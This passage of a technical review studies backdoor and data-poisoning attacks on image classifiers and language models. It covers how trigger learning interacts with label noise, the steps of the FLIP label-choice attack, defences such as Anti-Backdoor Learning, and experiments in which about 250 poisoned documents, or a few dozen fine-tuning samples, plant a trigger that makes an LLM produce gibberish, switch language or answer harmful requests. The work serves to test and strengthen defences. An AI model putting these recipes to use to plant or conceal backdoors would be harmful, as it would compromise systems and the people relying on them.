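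The three slower attacks were SIG, a clean-label attack that adds a faint wave pattern to the image, and FC and LBA, which work on the network's internal features. They also had the lowest attack success rates (ASRs) of the nine, at 99.46%, 88.52% and 99.13% respectively. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn stronger attacks faster. The ranking fits this, but eight of the nine ASRs were above 99%, so the experiment included only one clearly weaker attack.

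With the BadNets attack, loss on triggered samples fell faster at a 5% poisoning rate than at 1%, and faster still at 10%. But each epoch contains 5,000 triggered images at 10% and only 500 at 1%, so a faster drop per epoch doesn't show that the network learned more from each poisoned image. The difference between learning per epoch and learning per poisoned sample also matters when counting how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a language model.

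In *DLP*, Ying and Wu (2023) found the same order using training accuracy instead of loss. They tested BadNets and SIG, again with a WideResNet and 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, so this replicates the result in a very similar setting.

### A defence built on the difference in speed

Li and colleagues found that picking the samples with the lowest loss is a poor way to find triggered samples after 20 epochs of ordinary training, even if triggered samples reach a low loss first. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by BadNets, they looked at the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. Only 26% of these had the trigger, because many clean samples also had a low loss by then.

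Their defence therefore trains with a modified loss during the first 20 epochs:

$$\text{trapped loss} = \operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

While a sample's loss $\ell$ is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Below 0.5, the sign of the gradient flips, and training raises the loss again. The losses of clean samples stay near the threshold, while those of triggered samples fall fast enough to get past it. With this method, the 1% of samples with the lowest loss were all poisoned, on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets.

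The defence sets these 500 images aside as suspects and then trains on the full dataset for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy. In the last 20 epochs it minimizes

$$\text{average loss on the other samples} - \text{average loss on the isolated samples}$$

The minus sign makes the model unlearn the link between the trigger and the target label. Since all the poisoned samples share that link, 500 are enough even though another 4,500 remain in the training data. Deleting the 500 and retraining from scratch instead left ASR at 100%.

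| Attack on CIFAR-10, 10% poisoned | ASR, no defence | ASR, defended | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 100% | 3.04% | 85.43% | 86.11% |
| Blend (pattern over the whole image) | 100% | 16.23% | 84.51% | 84.06% |
| Dynamic (trigger varies by image) | 100% | 18.46% | 83.88% | 85.34% |
| SIG (faint wave, clean-label) | 99.46% | 0.09% | 84.16% | 88.27% |
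| Average of ten attacks | 97.73% | 7.69% | 83.55% | 84.76% |

The best of the three earlier defences that Li and colleagues tested left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 20.40%. Their own defence did worst against an attack that builds its trigger from a mixture of existing features, leaving an ASR of 29.81%. They suspect that Blend is difficult because its trigger mixes with the background and resembles natural artefacts. At a 1% poisoning rate, their defence left an ASR of at most 13.36% across six attacks. On unpoisoned data, it reduced accuracy from 89.12% to 88.41%.

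Ying and Wu argue that the filter is too inaccurate, and they rank samples by the entropy of the model's prediction instead. Entropy is low when the model is confident in any one class, regardless of the label. This could cause errors on a noisy dataset. If a network confidently recognizes a 3 labeled 8, the image has low entropy and high loss, so an entropy filter could mistake it for a triggered sample, while a loss filter would not.

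### When triggered samples don't stand out

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the loss curves of several attacks at different poisoning rates and trigger strengths. In most cases, loss on poisoned samples fell much faster than on clean ones, and it fell faster with higher poisoning rates or stronger triggers. After learning a poisoned sample, networks also rarely got it wrong in a later epoch.

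BadNets was an exception. In some runs, training loss on poisoned samples was no lower than on clean ones, yet ASR on test images was much higher than clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues suggest that random changes to the training images may have cut off the small trigger. This is plausible because a common form of augmentation adds a 4-pixel border to a 32 × 32 image and then crops it back to size at a random position. About 40% of the time, this completely removes a 3 × 3 patch in the extreme corner, leaving an ordinary image with a wrong label. If the model gives that label a 2% probability, the average loss on poisoned samples is about 1.5, even if the loss is zero whenever part of the patch remains. Test images aren't cropped, so the backdoor works on them. Li and colleagues trained their poisoned models without augmentation, which would explain why they didn't see this effect.

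The clean-label attack from Turner, Tsipras and Mądry's *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* is more worrying for the defence. It distorts images to make them harder to classify. When Wu and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 this way, none of the 500 samples that Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated had the trigger, whereas about 25 of 500 randomly chosen samples would have had it. The distortions probably kept the loss on these images above average, as intended. When they poisoned 10%, all 500 isolated samples had the trigger.

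The jump may occur because CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes. If the rates are shares of the whole dataset, a 10% rate poisons every image in the target class, so the trigger identifies the class perfectly. At 5%, half of the class has no trigger, and the network still has to learn its natural features. But the poisoning rate can't fully explain the jump, because Li and colleagues reported that their defence reduced the same attack's ASR from 54% to 0% at a 1% rate. They used a different network, and the two results together suggest that the order of learning for this attack depends heavily on the setup.

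### How much weight the poisoned samples need

The loss curves above follow a single model through training. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, instead compare finished models that gave different weights to the poisoned samples. For each weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1, they find the parameters $w$ that minimize

$$L(\text{clean samples}, w) + \beta\, L(\text{poisoned samples}, w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

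where $L$ is the loss and $\lambda\,\Omega(w)$ is a penalty on complexity. The backdoor learning curve plots loss on triggered *test* inputs against $\beta$. At $\beta=0$ the model ignores the poisoned samples, and at $\beta=1$ each counts as much as a clean one. If the curve falls steeply near zero, even slight influence from the poison is enough to teach the backdoor.

Cinà and colleagues summarize this with the slope at $\beta=0$, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1:

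$$\theta = -\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{triggered test}}}{\partial \beta}\bigg|_{\beta=0}\right)$$

A value near 0 means a little poison barely changes the loss, and a value near 1 means the loss falls steeply. For simple classifiers, calculating the slope doesn't require retraining on poisoned data for every setting.

The experiments on simple classifiers used two-class problems with only 1,500 training images, so they are useful evidence on small datasets. Weaker regularisation, a larger share of poisoned samples, and a larger or more visible trigger each made the curves steeper. Some strongly regularised classifiers resisted the backdoor and still had high accuracy on clean images, but fewer settings achieved both when the trigger was stronger.

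With neural networks, model size and training length had a similar effect. At 5% poisoning on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, ResNet18 classified 42% of triggered images as the attacker's class after 10 epochs and 53% after 50. The larger ResNet50 reached 72% and 81%. Clean accuracy also rose slightly with model size and training time, so limiting either to resist backdoors would slightly reduce it.

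The slope is less useful for deep networks. For ResNet18 trained for 10 epochs, the slope estimate at the smallest weight was 0.9955 at both 5% and 15% poisoning, although ASR was 42% in one case and 88% in the other. The arctangent maps all steep slopes to values close to 1, and the slope at zero weight is a poor predictor of where the curve ends.

Cinà and colleagues didn't vary label noise, but the logistic model from the previous section predicts that noise on clean labels makes a simple classifier learn the backdoor at a lower weight. In that model, 200 poisoned samples at weight $\beta$ have the same effect as $200\beta$ samples at full weight. With $\lambda=10$ and no noise on the poisoned labels, the backdoor succeeds above $\beta = 0.46$ when clean labels have 1% noise, and above $\beta = 0.14$ when they have 20%.

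### What to expect in a noisy dataset

These backdoor experiments didn't add accidental label errors, so predictions for a noisy dataset have to combine their results with the work on memorization. A high loss late in training suggests an accidental label error, although an unusual but correctly labeled image can also have a high loss. A very low loss early in training suggests a strong trigger, but it could also come from an especially easy clean image.

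How clearly the trigger stands out depends on which labels the noise affects. In the idealized ten-class example with 20% noise, correctly labeled clean samples settle at a loss of 0.22 before memorization starts. If the noise doesn't affect the attacker's labels, loss on triggered samples can approach zero, and the gap persists until the network memorizes individual samples. If the noise affects every label, triggered samples that keep the target label also settle at 0.22, though the network may reach that level sooner on them. A defender would then have to look for this difference in timing. Triggered samples that lost the target label would have a high loss and look like ordinary labeling errors.

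Label noise could also disrupt the 0.5 loss threshold in Anti-Backdoor Learning. At 40% noise, the idealized loss on correctly labeled clean samples is 0.51, just above the threshold, so the threshold would hardly affect them.

Rare triggers are difficult to isolate even without label noise. Li and colleagues note that some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned samples. If a dataset of 50,000 contains 50 poisoned samples and the defence isolates the 500 samples (1%) with the lowest loss, at least 90% of those will be clean. If the trigger is weak, the poisoned samples may not be in that 1%, because their loss can be much the same as that of ordinary clean images. The defence then needs other evidence in addition to loss.

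### Plot the curves for a training run

To plot a separate curve for each group, the tester has to know which samples are triggered and which labels are wrong. The simplest way to ensure this is to add a known trigger and known label errors to a copy of the dataset.

1. Divide the samples into clean, mislabeled and triggered groups, using the labels they end up with. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) points out that random relabelling leaves some labels correct by chance. With ten classes, this is about a tenth of them, and for these curves they belong in the clean group. Keep triggered samples that lost the target label separate from those that kept it.
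2. Measure every sample's loss several times during the first epoch and once after each later epoch. Pause training for each measurement and turn off augmentation and dropout, a regulariser that randomly disables parts of the network. Otherwise cropping can hide the trigger, as it may have done with BadNets.
3. Plot the median and the middle half of each group as well as the average, because a few samples with very high loss can dominate an average. With only five or ten triggered samples, plot each one.
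4. Measure the loss on the triggered images again with the trigger removed and the target label kept. This matters most for clean-label attacks, where loss can fall because the network has learned the target class. The trigger is contributing only if the loss is lower when it is present.
5. Plot ASR and clean accuracy on test data over the same period. For comparisons between datasets of different sizes, also mark how many triggered samples the network has processed, counting repeats.

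Training loss and ASR need to be read together:

| Loss on triggered training samples | ASR | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls well before clean loss | Rises at about the same time | The network has learned a strong trigger |
| Falls at about the same time as clean loss | Rises gradually | The trigger is weak or rare, and loss won't isolate it well |
| Falls late, along with loss on mislabeled samples | Stays near the unpoisoned baseline | The network has memorized the poisoned samples individually |
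| Stays high with augmentation on | Rises | Augmentation often removes the trigger during training |

If the loss curve for triggered samples falls first, a filter based on early loss could catch triggers of similar strength in that training setup. An attacker may have used a weaker trigger, so the test is more informative if the tester repeats it with fainter triggers and fewer poisoned samples until the curves overlap.

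## Test how label noise changes the attack

Experiments on label noise and backdoors have had different results, but these are compatible because the wrong labels fell on different samples in each experiment. In one, attacks worked just as well with a quarter of the labels randomized. In another, random labels cut a common attack's success rate from above 95% to 65%. In a third, wrong labels alone were enough to plant a backdoor.

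### Random labels on clean samples

In *BackdoorMBTI*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested four attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs, four on SST-2 film reviews and four on SpeechCommands, a set of short voice recordings. They poisoned 10% of the training set in each attack and, for the label-noise runs, changed 25% of the labels at random.

Their software adds the label noise before it adds the triggers, so every triggered sample has the target label and only clean samples have noisy labels.

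| Data (average of four attacks) | ASR, normal labels | ASR, label noise | Clean accuracy, normal labels | Clean accuracy, label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94.3% | 94.4% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Voice recordings | 93.3% | 94.7% | 88.9% | 87.8% |
| Film reviews | 98.8% | 99.2% | 86.1% | 85.6% |

ASR rose for ten of the twelve attacks and stayed at 100% for the other two. The direction fits the logistic model's prediction that noise on clean labels weakens what competes with the trigger, but the largest rise was only 3.7 points.

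This was a weak test of that prediction, because most of the attacks had little room to improve. In a separate series without label noise, Yu and colleagues measured an ASR of 75% at a 0.5% poisoning rate, 85% at 1% and 96% at 10%. An effect of noise would be much easier to see at the two lower poisoning rates. Yu and colleagues also tested only one noise rate and did not report how much the results varied between runs.

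The unchanged accuracy on photographs is odd, since random labels on a quarter of the training set would normally lower it somewhat. Short training may explain it. In another of their series, a network reached 75% clean accuracy after 10 epochs and 79% after 20, so a network at 77.6% had probably not trained for long. Training may have stopped before the network memorized many wrong labels. If so, the experiment can't show what happens to a backdoor in a network that trains long enough to fit those labels.

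### Does label noise make backdoors easier to detect?

Yu and colleagues also ran two detectors against all twelve attacks. Activation clustering groups samples by the network's internal responses and flags a suspicious group. STRIP blends each input with other inputs and flags it if the prediction stays confident. Average detection accuracy was 62.8% on normal data, 68.2% with label noise (Mann–Whitney p = 0.012) and 65.5% with noise in the inputs instead (p = 0.197). Yu and colleagues concluded that defences benefit from noise, particularly label noise.

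Most of that gain doesn't reflect better detection. With 10% of the samples poisoned, a detector that flags nothing is about 90% accurate, so a poor detector can improve its accuracy by flagging less. Activation clustering did this on photographs. Its reported scores imply that it flagged about 45% of all images on normal data and 30% with label noise. It caught about the same shares of the poisoned images, no better than random picking, yet its accuracy rose from 54% to 66%.

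Another large part of the gain comes from STRIP's result on an attack that uses an inaudible ultrasonic sound as the trigger, where its accuracy rose from 40% to 95%. That result and the four for activation clustering on photographs account for about four-fifths of the average improvement across the 24 combinations of attack and detector.

The p-value isn't conclusive either. The Mann–Whitney test assumes that the normal and noisy results are independent groups, but they come from the same 24 combinations, many of which share a dataset and a model. Accuracy rose in 16 combinations and fell in 8, and a sign test on that split gives p = 0.15.

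STRIP's results on film reviews are better evidence. With label noise, STRIP was more accurate and caught a larger share of the poisoned samples for all four attacks. A plausible reason is that noisy labels make a model less confident about ordinary inputs but not about triggered ones, whose labels the noise didn't change. This advantage might disappear if annotators mislabeled the triggered samples too.

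Some other defences did worse with label noise. On WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, label noise raised the ASR from 2% to 15% after Anti-Backdoor Learning, and from 23% to nearly 100% after a method that prunes suspicious parts of the network. The experiment therefore supports a narrow claim about STRIP, not the general claim that label noise helps defenders.

### Random labels on triggered samples

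Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, put the random labels on the poisoned samples instead, to test their own defence. The defence looks for samples that a network learns quickly and confidently, so an attacker who knew this might give some triggered samples random labels to make them harder to learn.

They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, and gave random labels to 10%, 30% or 50% of the poisoned images. The other 47,500 images kept their correct labels. Without random labels, all of these attacks had an ASR between 95% and 100%.

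| Attack, no defence | ASR, 10% random | ASR, 30% random | ASR, 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 99.3% | 92.0% | 73.2% |
| Blend (faint picture over the whole image) | 95.0% | 85.1% | 64.7% |
| IAB (trigger varies by image) | 98.8% | 89.5% | 71.3% |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 90.5% | 80.9% | 78.6% |
| ISSBA (invisible, varies by image) | 94.1% | 89.4% | 65.9% |
| LF (low-frequency pattern) | 97.0% | 88.0% | 71.4% |
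| A-Blend (random pieces of a faint picture) | 65.6% | 34.4% | 33.1% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 94.3% and 95.1% throughout, so it gave no hint of how well the backdoor worked.

The relabelled images must have caused most of the fall in ASR, because losing some poisoned samples can't explain it. Even at 50% noise, at least 1,250 triggered images still had the target label, and Tsipras and colleagues needed only 75 for a patch attack on the same dataset.

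The random labels lowered the attack success rate (ASR) more than expected from the label counts alone. If the random labels are spread evenly over all ten classes, about 55% of the triggered images in the 50% condition have the target label, and 5% have each of the other labels. A model that learned the most common label for triggered images would still have an ASR of 100%.

The results look more like partial memorization. A network that copied the label of the most similar triggered training image would have an ASR of about 91%, 73% and 55% in the three conditions. Six of the seven attacks roughly matched or exceeded those figures, but stayed well below 100% at 30% and 50% noise. A-Blend's ASR was far lower, perhaps because each training image shows only pieces of the trigger, which gives the network less to recognize.

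### Why random labels slow the trigger down

The gradients show where the slowdown comes from. For each sample, the usual loss pushes a class's score up by $1-p$ if the class is the sample's label and down by $p$ if it isn't, where $p$ is the model's current probability for that class. An untrained ten-class model has $p=0.1$ everywhere. If a share $r$ of the triggered samples have random labels, the average push from the trigger towards the target is

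$$\left(1-r+\frac{r}{10}\right)-\frac{1}{10}=0.9\,(1-r)$$

Random labels on half of the triggered samples therefore halve the initial push towards the trigger. The clean samples' push towards the natural features doesn't change, so the model no longer starts out learning the trigger faster than those features.

Zhao and Wressnegger measured the angle between the gradients of clean and poisoned samples for the Blend attack. In an ordinary backdoor, the gradients are almost at right angles, so a training step that teaches the trigger hardly disturbs what the network is learning about the classes. With more random labels, the angle shrank. This is probably because the network can fit a triggered image with a random label only by using the image's own details, which also matter for clean images.

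The second measure was entropy, which is high when a model is unsure of its prediction. With more random labels, entropy on poisoned samples fell more slowly. During the first 30 epochs, the network was often less certain about poisoned samples than about clean ones, which reverses the usual pattern.

Slow learning only partly explains this reversal. In the 50% condition, a network that had learned the trigger perfectly but memorized nothing would give the target label a probability of 55%. The entropy of that prediction is 1.68, compared with a maximum of 2.30 for ten equally likely classes. Entropy on triggered samples can therefore be high even when the network has learned the trigger well, because label noise makes the trigger an unreliable predictor of the target label.

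Random labels make the backdoor weaker but harder to remove. With IAB, raising the share of random labels from 10% to 50% reduced ASR from 99% to 71% in undefended networks, but increased it from 6% to 30% after the defence.

Careless annotators working for the victim would produce a different result because they would also mislabel clean samples. Random labels are also milder than corrected ones. If annotators gave triggered images their true labels, every label would match the images' natural features, whereas most random labels match neither those features nor the trigger.

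### WaNet's noise mode adds correct labels

WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) has a training option that is easy to confuse with label noise. The attacker gives the target label to images with one particular warp, and also warps some extra images in randomly varied ways but keeps their true labels. The "noise" in this option is the random variation in the warp.

These extra labels are all correct, and they train the network to ignore similar distortions and respond only to the exact warp. Random labels on images with the real trigger instead train it not to rely on the trigger.

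Zhao and Wressnegger use twice as many extra images as poisoned ones, so their 5% poisoning rate gives 2,500 poisoned images and 5,000 extra ones. Counting every warped image without the target label as a labelling error would give a noise rate of 67% on the altered samples, when the true rate is zero.

### Wrong labels chosen by an attacker

The FLIP attack creates a backdoor by changing only the training labels, so the training images never contain the trigger. Jha and colleagues choose the wrong labels in three steps.

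1. The attacker privately trains a model with an ordinary backdoor, using triggered images of trucks labeled as deer, and saves its parameters at many points in training.
2. The attacker replaces the triggered images with clean ones and searches for labels that would move the model's parameters in nearly the same way. At this stage, each label can be a mixture of classes.
3. The attacker scores each image by how strongly the search prefers a wrong class to the right one. The images with the highest scores get the wrong label, and all others keep the right one.

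Let $\theta_k$ be the saved parameters, $\theta_{k+1}$ the parameters after a step on the triggered data, and $\phi_{k+1}$ the parameters after a step on clean images with the new labels. The search minimizes

$$\frac{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\rVert^2}$$

A value of zero would mean that the new labels have exactly the same effect on the model as the triggered images.

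Jha and colleagues compared FLIP with relabelling randomly chosen trucks as deer. The trigger was a faint wave pattern. They averaged each result over ten trained networks. ASR here is the share of triggered trucks that the network classified as deer. Clean accuracy was 92.38% with no wrong labels.

| Labels changed | FLIP: ASR | FLIP: clean accuracy | Random trucks: ASR | Random trucks: clean accuracy |
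|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 87.2% | 91.73% | 7.7% | 91.71% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 99.4% | 90.68% | 16.2% | 90.95% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 99.8% | 89.87% | 23.0% | 90.04% |
| 5,000 (10%) | Not reported | Not reported | 94.9% | 82.97% |

In the last row, every truck has the label "deer", because CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images of trucks. A network trained this way classifies trucks as deer with or without the trigger, so the row is not evidence that enough random errors can plant a backdoor.

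The same is probably true of the smaller random sets. Trucks make up a tenth of the test images. If all the lost accuracy came from trucks, the network trained with 1,000 random label changes misclassified about 14% of them without any trigger, which is close to the 16.2% ASR. For 1,500 changes, both figures are about 23%. The network seems to have learned from the random labels to confuse the two classes, but nothing about the wave pattern. On the same assumption, the network trained with FLIP would misclassify at most about 17% of trucks without the trigger, whereas it misclassified 99.4% with it.

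FLIP's main weakness is that it lowers clean accuracy. Changing 1,000 labels lowers it by 1.8 percentage points according to the abstract, or 1.7 according to the detailed results. The same number of random changes lowers it by 1.4 points, so most of the loss comes simply from mislabeling trucks. A dirty-label attack that adds triggered copies avoids this loss because the original images keep their labels. One conventionally backdoored model in the same study reached about 93.9% clean accuracy, apparently with a network that reaches 94.1% without poisoning. A victim might not notice a loss of 1.7 points without a clean model to compare against, but the loss limits how many labels the attacker can change.

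The attack's success depends on the trigger, how much the attacker knows, and the victim's choice of network. With 1,000 changes, a trigger of three altered pixels reached an ASR of only 21%. An attacker who knew 20% of the victim's training images reached 16%, and one who knew 80% reached 97%. On VGG-19, the attack reached only 48%, even when the attacker had prepared the labels with the same type of network.

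When someone trains a new model on an existing model's predictions, the labels are probabilities, and counting wrong labels can miss such an attack completely. In a version of FLIP for this setting, each label was 80% the true class and 20% the attacker's mixture, so the true class always had the highest probability. ASR still reached 86%, with clean accuracy only 0.4 points below normal.

These results show that a dataset's noise rate is a poor measure of its backdoor risk. Ordinary labeling errors at a 2% rate are very unlikely to fall on the images that FLIP would choose, but changing 2% of labels can be enough to plant a backdoor when an attacker chooses them. Label audits and losses designed for noisy labels therefore need testing against errors chosen by an attacker as well as random ones.

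### What noise might do to a clean-label attack

Neither the label-noise results of Yu and colleagues nor the random-label results of Zhao and Wressnegger include a clean-label attack, so the effects below are inferences.

Label noise could help a clean-label attacker if it is already in the dataset when the attacker picks images by label. With 20% symmetric noise and ten equal classes, a fifth of the images labeled 7 show some other digit. If the attacker adds the trigger to 500 images labeled 7, about 100 of them are accidentally dirty-label samples.

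Label noise might turn a weak attack into a strong one. Tsipras and colleagues found that adding a plain trigger to 1,250 correctly labeled images of one class rarely worked. With 20% noise, about 250 of the 1,250 images with that label would belong to other classes, without the attacker changing any labels. That is more than three times the 75 dirty-label images that were enough in their experiments.

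If the attacker uses only genuine 7s, the result depends on whether the noise also affects the triggered images.

*Noise on clean samples only.* A 7 without the trigger has the label 7 in 80% of cases, and a 7 with the trigger always does. The trigger now carries information that the shape doesn't, so the network has a reason to learn it. In the two-class logistic model, with $a$ as the strength of the natural evidence and $\lambda$ as the penalty, the attack succeeds when the poison count exceeds

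$$\lambda a\,(1+e^{2a})$$

With $\lambda=10$ as before, the clean-label attack needs about 450,000 samples at 1% noise, 236 at 20% and 13 at 40%, while the dirty-label attack needed 92, 28 and 8. Noise on clean labels could therefore remove most of the clean-label attack's disadvantage, though the exact counts mean little for a deep network.

When the noise applies to all samples, 80% of the 7s have the right label whether or not they have the trigger. The trigger adds no information, so the logistic model gives it a weight of zero however many images the attacker poisons. Distorting the images, as Tsipras and colleagues did, could restore the attack. If the network would classify a distorted 7 as a 3 without the trigger, but the image is usually labeled 7, the network has to use the trigger to predict the label.

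If only the triggered samples have noisy labels, a 7 with the trigger is less likely to be labeled 7 than one without it. The model would learn the trigger as evidence against the target class, so adding the trigger would make it less likely to predict that class.

### A grid for further tests

A tester can separate these effects by varying the noise rate, the poison count and which samples receive the noise. The grid below covers dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The percentages are the published ASR ranges without a defence, and a dash marks a combination that neither study reports in its tables.

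| Samples with noise | Noise rate | 50 poisoned | 500 poisoned | 2,500 poisoned | 5,000 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 85% (Yu and colleagues) | 95–100% (Zhao and Wressnegger) | 83–100% (Yu and colleagues) |
| Clean only | 25% | – | – | – | 83–100% (Yu and colleagues) |
| Clean only | 50% | – | – | – | – |
| Triggered only | 10% | – | – | 66–99% (Zhao and Wressnegger) | – |
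| Triggered only | 25% | – | – | – | – |
| Triggered only | 30% | – | – | 34–92% (Zhao and Wressnegger) | – |
| Triggered only | 50% | – | – | 33–79% (Zhao and Wressnegger) | – |
| Both | 25% | – | – | – | – |
| Both | 50% | – | – | – | – |

The published cells all have at least 500 poisoned images, and those with noise have at least 2,500. The two studies also used different training settings, so the difference between their rows isn't due only to where the noise fell. The most useful cells to fill first are those with 50 and 500 poisoned images at 25% noise, for all three placements and with the same network, because ASR has room to rise or fall with so few poisoned images.

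## Test whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters

In most experiments that separate the two, the number of poisoned samples predicts a backdoor's success much better than their share of the training data. For example, 250 poisoned documents worked about as well among 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments) as among 12 billion. But a lot of clean data can weaken an attack that barely works, and under some conditions clean data makes a backdoor stronger.

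### Two ways to enlarge a dataset

A tester who makes a training set ten times larger can hold either the poison count or the poisoning rate fixed. Each explanation predicts a different pair of results:

| If success depends only on | Same count, more clean data | Same rate, more data |
|---|---|---|
| Poison count | ASR stays the same | ASR rises |
| Poisoning rate | ASR falls | ASR stays the same |

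Li and Liu's experiment on handwritten digits kept the share of poisoned samples fixed as the dataset grew. The attack success rate (ASR) rose sharply with dataset size, so the share can't be the whole explanation. But this design adds clean and poisoned samples together, so isolating the effect of the clean data requires keeping the number of poisoned samples fixed.

Training length can distort the results of either design. With a fixed number of epochs, a network sees each poisoned sample equally often in both datasets but takes ten times as many training steps on the larger one. With a fixed number of steps, it sees each poisoned sample in the larger dataset a tenth as often. A tester has to choose whether to fix epochs or steps and report the choice.

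Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, argued that the poisoning rate is a poor basis for comparing attacks, because success at the same rate can depend strongly on the size of the dataset. The choice of network also mattered in their tests. One backdoor attack with 800 poisoned CIFAR-10 images succeeded in 69% of trials on a variant of AlexNet, but in as few as 18% on the newer ResNet-18. Someone comparing a small dataset in one paper with a large dataset in another could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of size.

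### An early test on captioned images

Carlini and Terzis (2021) kept the number of poisoned samples fixed in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They attacked CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned images by placing each image close to its caption in a shared space. The attacker adds a small patch to varied images and gives them captions about the target class, so that the model places any patched image near that class.

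Training on larger datasets would have required too much compute, so the researchers cut a set of 3 million images down to as few as 50,000. They trained eight models per setting and measured how much more similar the model's representations of two images became when both had the patch. This measure tracks attack success rate (ASR) but varies less between runs.

With 300 poisoned images, the attack was about equally strong at every dataset size. With 75, it stayed strong up to a million images and weakened at 2 and 3 million. Carlini and Terzis suggested that once a model has trained on the poisoned samples often enough, adding clean data makes no difference.

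The results don't fully separate count from rate, though. With 300 poisoned images, the rate never fell below 0.01%. With 75, the attack still worked at 0.0075% and weakened only at 0.0038% and below. A minimum rate between 0.0038% and 0.0075% would explain the data just as well as a minimum count. Deciding between the explanations would require testing 300 poisoned images in about 12 million, the same rate as 75 in 3 million.

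### 250 documents among billions of tokens

Souly, Rando and colleagues ran a far larger fixed-count test on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. For each of the eight combinations of model size and data amount, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They ran each setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

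Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, instead of ASR. They compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

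With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was more than 200 for all models at the end of training. These documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model, or about one document per 48 million tokens, and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, or about one per billion. The attack failed with 100 documents, so the threshold in this setup lies between 100 and 250.

The timing of the backdoor also fits the idea that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share. The poisoned documents were spread evenly on average, so models halfway through training had trained on about half of them, whatever the size of the dataset. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, most clearly with 500 poisoned documents.

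Model size may confound this result, because the largest model was trained on the largest dataset. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, larger models were easier to backdoor. A network with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. If larger language models also learn more from each poisoned document, that could hide a small effect of diluting the poison with clean data. The runs at half and double the usual amount of data avoid this problem, but they cover only a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

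### A different backdoor in a partly trained model

The gibberish attack is simple, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. When they varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%, the attack success rate was similar for models that had trained on the same number of poisoned samples.

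They then trained three checkpoints, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, on a few batches of only poisoned samples. With the learning rate held constant, all three reached a high ASR after four poisoned batches, although the last had been trained on four times as much clean data as the first.

Four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned samples, far more than 250. Part of the difference probably comes from concentrating the poisoned samples in so few batches, and part may come from the behaviour itself. The figure of 250 is therefore not a general threshold for backdoors in language models.

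### A hundredfold range in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, allows a cleaner test because the model stays the same while the amount of data grows. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger and refuse them otherwise. For every poisoned sample, the training set had one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The remaining samples were harmless. As they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, the attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples.

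They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface, again with a trigger for German. In training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, ASR passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned samples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. Most settings had only two or three runs, and many in the largest set had one, so the experiments could have missed a modest increase in the number of poisoned samples required.

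### What changes the required count

Learning rate mattered much more than dataset size. In sets of 1,000 samples, raising GPT-3.5-turbo's learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 reduced the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% ASR from 90 to 20. Llama also needed fewer poisoned samples at higher learning rates.

*The order of the data* can also matter. The attack on Llama was strongest when the poisoned samples were mixed evenly with the rest. When they all came first, later clean training reduced ASR to almost zero. When they all came last, 100 or more worked well but 20 did not, even though 20 at the start of fine-tuning were enough to plant the backdoor before the clean data weakened it. The model needed fewer poisoned samples at the end if it had first trained on 1,000 clean samples instead of 10,000. Earlier clean data therefore made the backdoor harder to learn, which is a clear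 exception to the finding that the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

*Poison density* is the share of poisoned samples within a batch. In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth, at densities of 10%, 25% and 50%. For a given number of poisoned samples, the frequency of poisoned batches made little difference, but at higher densities the model needed more poisoned samples to learn the backdoor. A possible reason is that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the rule, and a batch produces one update even if it contains 500 poisoned samples. The density effect is unlikely to matter much in a real attack, where a few poisoned documents would be scattered through a huge dataset.

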